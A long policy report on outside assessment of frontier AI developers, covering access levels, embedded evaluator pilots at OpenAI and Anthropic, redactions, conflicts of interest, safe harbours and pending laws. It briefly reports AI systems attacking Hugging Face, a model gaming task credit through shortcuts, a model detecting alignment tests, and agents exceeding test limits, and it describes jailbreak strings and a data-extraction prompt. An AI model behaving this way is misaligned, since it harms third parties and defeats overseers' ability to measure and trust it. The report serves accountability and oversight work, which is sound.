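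Until recently, outside testing often meant trying the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage inside a company long before release. It cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

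### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. They then define three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough | What an assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
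| AL1, "black box" | Sends prompts and reads replies, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models | That certain dangers exist, but a clean result is weak evidence |
| AL2, "grey box" | Also sees some of the model's internal numbers | Substantial | Large jumps in ability | More about whether a failure reflects inability or refusal |
| AL3, "white box" | Sees all the internals and can train the model further | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or when the release depends on the result | The most accurate estimate of what the model could do |

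Suppose a model gives the right answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question only 1 per cent of the time. An assessor with AL1 access who asks the question 20 times has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing the right answer. An assessor with AL2 access might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each next word and would reveal the 1 per cent straight away. An assessor with AL3 access could train the model to stop refusing and then measure how well it can answer such questions.

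Time matters because assessors have to adapt their tests to each model and repair the ones that break. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In the taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues, the longest category of access time is more than 20 working days. They believe their three access levels match the standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word.

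OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples of how much access and effort can change a result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR's staff read the records and found that the model had exploited shortcuts to get credit for some tasks. In a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and scores were still rising, so an assessor with a small budget would have underestimated the danger.

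Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test if a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of these runs its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. None of the comparison runs showed such signs. An assessor who saw only the answers would have trusted them too much. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5.

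*Frontier AI Auditing* ranks audits by how much confidence they justify. At AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), which the paper considers the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, and says AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

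Deep access to a model does not guarantee a high level of assurance. An assessor could have full access to one model's internals and still know nothing about a more capable model that the developer's staff use every day. Because models change so often, the paper also recommends that each audit state the conditions under which it is valid and expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

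### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessments in September 2026. It wants assessors to examine its safety cases, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a company is managing an activity's risks adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the safety case's conditions, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wants them to attack its safeguards with grey-box access.

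The same document gives developers time to fix what assessors find before publication and lets them request redactions. A delay is standard practice for software flaws, because publishing an unrepaired one helps attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its users, because attackers can do little with that information and customers would want it. Any delay should have a fixed limit, or a developer could postpone a report until it had replaced the model.

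Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first agreements on November 16. They are with four organisations, which have quite different jobs:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
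| Goodfire | The inside of models, to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's models, through Goodfire's own analysis software |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents |

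Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff, each approved by OpenAI, will work at the company for six weeks from early December. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays no fee. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI refuses. It has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and may request redactions of intellectual property and other "non-public information". The last category could cover almost everything the assessors learn, since they are working inside the company to see things that are not public.

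A second, more serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will have access to at least one. Apollo Research had argued two months earlier that some of the worst risks may come from internal use. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving OpenAI's engineers, it could not tell the public. It would still include the finding in its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes about access and redactions. This is much better than reporting only to the team responsible for the model, but the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment.

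Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the deal.

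Separate rules apply to what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps gossip and honest mistakes out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether facts that were never logged are published.

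Critics thought that these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees "tell you what you're missing". If employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

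Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits on Apollo's access might prevent it from reaching a definite conclusion. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it breaks Altman's promise. Both judgements seem fair, because six people working inside the company for four months can learn far more than an outside team that gets the finished model for a few days, but they can't see everything an employee sees.

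### What METR could and could not publish about Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. This matters for safety because very fast progress would leave less time to find and repair faults. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

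METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence is public. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, but different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models in the analysis gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

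Readers cannot see most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

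Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If METR published a method that doubled the speed of AI development, other companies could copy it and make the danger worse. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to put it together. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, and the redactions prevent the public from finding out.

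METR could still see uncertainty that Anthropic's public reports left out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but thought a speedup above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but it would have been more informative to give the estimate as about 2.

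METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outside body could therefore read a confidential report, disagree with part of it and say so in public.

Anthropic has changed its terms for publishing outside reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. On October 15, the company announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff got company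 hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic had a veto over the earlier review but redacted nothing from it. That review relied only on a risk report. The assessment a few weeks later used sensitive data from across the company, and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. As assessors get deeper access, they will see more that a developer has good reason to hide, so the right to publish conclusions becomes more important.

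As one safeguard, the assessor can also judge the redactions. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. A second assessor could read the redacted evidence and report whether it reached the same conclusion. Developers could also publish redacted material after a fixed period, since a training secret that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in two years.

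### Whether an expert verdict can replace the evidence

The case for accepting some redactions is that many details about AI systems are rightly confidential and need expert interpretation anyway. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this with financial auditing, in which accountants see a company's private records and investors see the accountants' opinion. It recommends giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, when the public gets a shorter one.

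Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to compare AI assessors to accountants. Accountants check figures against settled rules, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. If experts don't yet agree on what counts as good evidence, readers have to trust an assessor's judgement without being able to examine its reasoning, and other researchers can't use the evidence to develop better standards.

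Cotra's argument is strongest for claims about a model's motives and weakest for simple facts. An assessor can reliably confirm that a company ran a certain test on a certain date, or that a monitor covered 90 per cent of internal use, without publishing the records. The reasoning matters more than the verdict for a conclusion such as "this model is unlikely to sabotage our research". Developers should therefore have to meet a higher standard before redacting evidence for such conclusions, even though this will sometimes give rivals useful information.

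### Why developers limit access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Giving assessors access raises similar worries. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design. Assessors may also get a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, which a dishonest assessor could use to plan a cyberattack. An assessor who works with several developers might also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. This is a practical concern because METR now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

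Assessors can also be easier targets than the companies they examine. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

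Tests can be dangerous too. In incidents that came to light in August 2026, AI models acted beyond the intended limits of outside tests. METR checked its own evaluations that month, and an initial scan found no evidence that any agent had hacked third parties. Such incidents give developers a reason to insist on strict containment and to want assessors to work in an environment the developer secures. But the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own systems, so moving a test onto a developer's premises does not by itself make it safe. The move also makes it easier for the developer to watch the assessors' work.

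Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries. Assessors can use temporary accounts, read the most sensitive documents in a room on site, and work on systems that record who opened each file. These measures take up staff time, which is a burden for a company preparing a release, but a single liaison officer and standard contract terms would reduce it.

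Security is a good reason to control what assessors can copy and which model weights they can access. It is a much weaker reason to control which employees they may interview, since assessors already under confidentiality agreements could hear the same sensitive facts from an approved employee. Security also does not require a complete ban on publishing results about internal models. For example, an assessor could report that an unnamed internal model had evaded its monitors without explaining how, which would help attackers very little.

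### Money, careers and the fear of losing access

METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it uses free access to their models. Its access for the work at Anthropic included free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Free tokens are worth money, but an assessor can't easily spend them on salaries, so they create less dependence than a fee. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

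An assessor that refuses fees can still have financial ties that raise questions. Transluce, which relies partly on donations from Anthropic employees, is now assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The donations are unconditional, so they are a weak reason to doubt its findings, but readers are right to want them disclosed. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz, who thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it may do a lot for safety without being much of an independent check. An assessor that might later be sold could also be reluctant to embarrass a likely buyer, even if the buyer never mentions a sale.

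People also move between assessors and developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, and Jasmine Wang, who led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, both later joined OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, but an assessor who hopes to be hired by a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, and OpenAI's new programme includes rules on them. Few people have the necessary skills, so long periods would keep scarce experts from work they are needed for. A one-year ban on assessing a former employer, with freedom to assess other developers, would probably address most of the conflict of interest.

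Developers have sometimes responded to calls for audits by pointing out that hardly any outside organisation could do one properly. This was reasonable when assessors were few and inexperienced, but it is partly circular, because people learn to audit a company by getting access to one. METR's work at Anthropic took only a little over half a year of one person's time in total. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that organisations lacking some of the expertise could form consortia or subcontract the work they can't do, which would also help new assessors learn from experienced ones.

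An assessor that depends on a developer's permission may soften its criticism to avoid losing access. METR's record is some evidence against this. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and poorly designed questions, among other faults. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. But METR is so well known that excluding it would have looked bad, and a small organisation might not be treated the same way. Developers could reduce this fear of losing access by signing contracts that cover several assessments and by giving written reasons if they end a contract early.

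Employees who help assessors may be afraid too. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The three argue in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. They deny being the source of a leak to the press. The letter gives only their side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for the firings, but employees who don't know the rules are likely to say less to assessors. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

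### Researchers who work without an invitation

Many useful findings come from people no developer has asked for help. They have ordinary accounts, so they usually get AL1 access or less, with commercial safety filters on and limits on the number of requests. They can lose their accounts for sending the harmful requests that a safety test requires. In the United States, a developer might also accuse them of breaking anti-hacking law.

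A safe harbour is a promise that people who follow certain rules will not be punished for their research. In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy is valuable, but it does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it may not cover someone who studies a chatbot's bias or dishonesty instead of a security flaw. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI developers to protect good-faith testing of their models.

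*Frontier AI Auditing* calls on governments and developers to offer targeted safe harbours. Researchers would qualify only if they followed established good practice, which might mean using their own accounts, leaving other people's data alone and reporting serious flaws privately first. An attacker could still pretend to be a researcher, but would have trouble explaining why they had reported nothing. The paper also warns against creating a gap in liability, where nobody is responsible if a test causes harm.

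A legal promise is of limited use to researchers if an automatic filter closes their accounts first. Developers could let researchers register their projects and quickly appeal account closures to a human. An independent body would be better placed than the developer to approve the projects, for the same reasons that apply to hazardous testing tools.

Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. In 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The team told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Telling one company first works when a flaw affects only that company, but many flaws affect several. In the same year, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere found strings of apparently meaningless text that made openly available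 models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard, so telling only one developer would have left users of the others exposed.

In 2025, a group led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared centre that would send each report to every developer the flaw might affect. The centre would need better security than most research groups have, because its descriptions of many unrepaired flaws would attract thieves. It would also have to decide which reports were urgent. The severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google could help, if people outside those companies also have a say in the ratings.

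## What law and public money can do

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily give outside assessors access, on terms the companies largely set. Governments can make some access compulsory and fund tools that no developer owns. Many of the legal powers they could use are decades old and grew out of disputes over telephones, medicines and ski passes, but hardly anyone has yet applied them to AI assurance tools.

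### Why small purchases escape merger review

American law forbids any acquisition that may substantially reduce competition, whatever its size. But the authorities usually learn of a deal in advance only if the companies have to report it, which in 2026 generally applied to deals starting at $133.9 million. The companies then have to wait, normally for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. Officials can sue to block the deal or accept conditions instead. The European Commission let Google buy Fitbit in 2020 after Google promised, among other things, to keep certain data and software connections open to competitors for ten years. A similar condition could require an AI developer that buys a testing company to keep the company's services available to rival developers.

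Most testing companies are too small for this to help. The US Federal Trade Commission counted 616 purchases of more than $1 million that five large technology companies made between 2010 and 2019 without having to report them. The economist Thomas Wollmann found that after Congress raised the reporting threshold from $10 million to $50 million in 2001, investigations of the newly exempt deals almost stopped, and companies bought more of their direct competitors in that size range. His findings and the cluster of drug deals just below the threshold suggest that companies notice where it is.

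The European Union decides which mergers and acquisitions to review mainly by the companies' sales, so the purchase of a promising start-up with few customers falls outside its rules. The Commission tried to close this gap by reviewing small deals at the request of member countries. In 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission cannot do this if the requesting country has no power to review the deal itself.

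Hiring a team without review is even easier, because the American reporting duty covers shares and assets, and an employment contract is neither. An exclusive licence that comes with the hiring may count as an asset. Britain's competition authority takes a broader view. In September 2024 it decided that Microsoft's hiring of nearly all the staff of Inflection AI, along with a licence to its technology, was a merger it could investigate. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor.

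No competition authority appears to have challenged the purchase of an AI testing company. A simple improvement would be to require notice, whatever the price, when a developer of leading models buys a company that tests its competitors' models or hires most of that company's staff. The authority could then ask for continued service or an open release of the code. The delay might put off some buyers and make it a little harder for founders to sell, but few deals would need more than a short review.

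### Duties to deal with rivals

The owner of a useful tool is normally free to refuse to sell it. The main American exception comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case in which the owner of three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, ended a joint ticket with the fourth and refused to sell tickets to that competitor even at full price. The owner lost, but in 2004 the court placed the case "at or near the outer boundary" of antitrust liability. A developer would therefore have the best chance of winning against a dominant company that had profitably sold it a testing tool and then cut it off. It would have almost no chance of getting a tool that the owner had never sold, such as GPT-Red.

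A European case offers a closer parallel to a benchmark. IMS Health sold data on drug sales in Germany, broken down into 1,860 areas. Drug companies had built their own systems around these areas and did not want data in any other form, so a new competitor could hardly sell to them without copying the map. The EU's highest court ruled in 2004 that refusing a licence could be illegal if the material was indispensable, the refusal kept a new product off the market and eliminated competition there, and the owner had no good reason to refuse.

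An industry-standard safety test with years of comparable scores might meet these conditions, but a tool with nine open-source substitutes would not. The bigger problem is that a legal case can take nine years, and few AI tests stay useful that long. Microsoft's competitors complained in 1998 that it was withholding the information they needed to connect their products to Windows, and the case lasted until 2007.

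### Forced licences and publicly funded inventions

A compulsory licence lets someone use an invention without the owner's consent, usually for a fee. The United States has no general system of such licences, but one exception lets the federal government and its contractors use any patented invention for government work. The owner can only sue for reasonable compensation. A government institute could therefore use a patented method of testing models even if the owner objected, but this exception would not cover a private assessor working for itself.

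The Clean Air Act has a rule that would suit safety technology better. If companies can't meet certain pollution limits without a patented method, and have no reasonable alternative, a court can order the patent owner to license it on reasonable terms. Apparently nobody has ever used this power, but it makes it harder to argue that a pollution limit would create a monopoly. A similar argument helped defeat the table-saw rule.

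Courts have also forced companies to license patents to settle competition cases. In 1956, the Bell telephone company had to license nearly 8,000 patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation by other companies, but only outside telecommunications. Bell still dominated its own industry and could keep competitors out in other ways. A developer forced to license its testing patents would likewise keep its hidden test questions, records of past failures and models.

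The US government has further rights in inventions it helps fund. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university or company can own an invention it makes with federal money, but the government gets a free licence for its own use. The funding agency can also "march in" and make the owner license others, for example if the owner is not bringing the invention into use or reasonably meeting a health or safety need. No agency used this power in the law's first 45 years. Senator Patrick Leahy asked the National Institutes of Health to consider using it for Myriad's genetic tests in 2013, without success.

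March-in rights would be of limited use for AI tools because they cover inventions, while most assurance tools consist of software and data. Under the usual federal contract terms, the government may copy and change software that a contractor writes with public money. But if the contractor has permission to claim copyright, the government may not distribute the program to the public. A federal programme for small businesses goes further and generally protects their data from disclosure for 20 years. An agency that wants the public to have a tool should therefore write public release into the contract before it pays, when it has the most bargaining power.

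### Conditions on purchases and grants

A government can attach conditions to its purchases without passing a new law. Encryption is the best precedent, since companies pay for slow and expensive validation of their encryption products largely because federal agencies won't buy them without it. A government that buys AI models could require the seller to let outsiders repeat its safety tests and publish the results, which would override any DeWitt clause for that product. Such conditions bind only companies that want to sell to the government, though most large developers do.

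The conditions can also serve political ends. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Reasonable people disagree about what neutrality means, so whoever writes the test has considerable influence over the models' answers. An agency that makes a test a condition of sale should publish its method, especially when the subject is controversial.

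Grants and prizes have already produced open tools similar to those this report covers. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, the seven teams' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws. The winning team received $4 million, and all seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open source.

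The contest shows that companies and universities will build advanced tools for public release if somebody pays them to. But these systems were much weaker than Mythos, and a prize does not pay for upkeep after the contest. A funder could hold back part of the prize money and pay it over several years to whoever maintains the tool.

### What the rules require in December 2026

California's law on leading AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of the results and of any part outside evaluators played, though they don't have to hire any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a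 guide to putting the law into practice, describes the law as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safeguards while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 kept the earlier bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of verifying them. They are right about the audits but wrong that SB 53 also dropped civil penalties, since it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar disclosure duties and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

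The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with standardised, up-to-date methods, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find any after a proper search. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

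Under the code, developers also promise to give some independent researchers free access to a model after its release, and not to retaliate against them if they follow the code's rules. A developer normally can't delay publication of the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days. This is better than the open-ended redaction terms that some embedded assessors have accepted. But the developer still chooses the evaluators, and it publishes only summaries of its safety documents, and only when its duties make them necessary.

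The US government's main system for reviewing AI models is voluntary and secret. It is based on an executive order of June 2, 2026, and gives the government early access to leading models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. A company can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know the rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune (2026). In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined others in asking the president to publish the framework.

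In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also signed a separate accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each has agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. A company could keep this promise by signing a contract that day, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

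Some groups want Congress to replace such promises with legal requirements. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". One signatory, FAR.AI, tests models' safeguards and might get more work from mandatory audits, but most of the others had no such interest.

### Three bills in Congress

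Three proposals were before Congress in early December, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers. *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the July version. Large developers would have to undergo an independent audit every year and publish a redacted report. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. The July version would also have stopped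 states from imposing new duties in these areas. The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It also uses private verifiers, but developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Sara Jacobs' office. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

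| Rule | Is outside assessment compulsory? | Who approves the assessors? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Nobody | Safety framework and summary of results |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Nobody | Similar to California |
| EU AI Act and code | Usually, for companies that sign the code | The developer, using the code's criteria | Summaries, where necessary |
| US review framework | No, the government reviews models by agreement | The government does the work itself | The government has not released the rules |
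| White House accord | No, but six companies have promised to hire auditors | The developer chooses | No duty to publish reported |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Yes | Commerce Department licenses verifiers | Redacted audit report |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | A Commerce regulator would run the system | No duty to publish reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | The government supplies the evaluators | Sponsors promise more transparency |

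None of these rules appears to require developers or assessors to publish the test software. Keeping test questions hidden is reasonable, but without the software, the public could be unable to repeat any of the tests, even under a strict audit law. Congress could require assessors to publish their methods and scoring rules, and to use software that any other licensed assessor can run.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act also defines acceptable safety as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is very difficult to judge. Two honest verifiers could study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, depending on how they value a medical discovery against a small chance of disaster. Because the standard is so loose, it matters a great deal who picks and pays the verifier.

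### What happened to credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began selling its ratings to investors in 1909. In the early 1970s, the main agencies began charging bond issuers instead of investors, partly because photocopiers had made it easy to share ratings without paying.

The US government then made ratings nearly compulsory. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings, but only if the ratings came from an agency it recognised. It first recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Over the next 25 years it recognised only four more, and mergers brought the number back to three. For most of this time the SEC published no criteria for approval. A new agency needed a national reputation to be recognised, but had trouble building one while investors had a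 legal reason to prefer its competitors.

The agencies gave their top rating to huge numbers of securities built from risky home loans. The government's inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. A collapse in house prices that few people expected explains some of these downgrades, so the figure alone doesn't prove that the fees distorted the ratings.

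Better evidence comes from the 1970s. Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Because the bonds were the same, a change in their quality can't easily explain this.

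More competition did not solve the problem. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, which competed with two larger rating agencies. As Fitch gained market share in an industry, the larger agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less accurately. An issuer that disliked one agency's opinion could more easily switch to another.

AI developers could shop for assessors in the same way. In the earlier made-up example, an independent tester passed 95 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, and a pass raised a reader's confidence that a model was safe from 50 to 83 per cent. Suppose the developer can privately try three such testers, all honest and with independent errors, and publish only the best result. An unsafe model would then have a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one pass, and a published pass should raise the reader's confidence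 to only 67 per cent.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes Anthropic's own draft law, which would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition is necessary but too weak. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the three big credit rating agencies to charge for reviewing certain mortgage securities even when the issuer chose another agency. This removed the most direct reward for a good rating, but the agencies still had a reason to please issuers who might hire them again.

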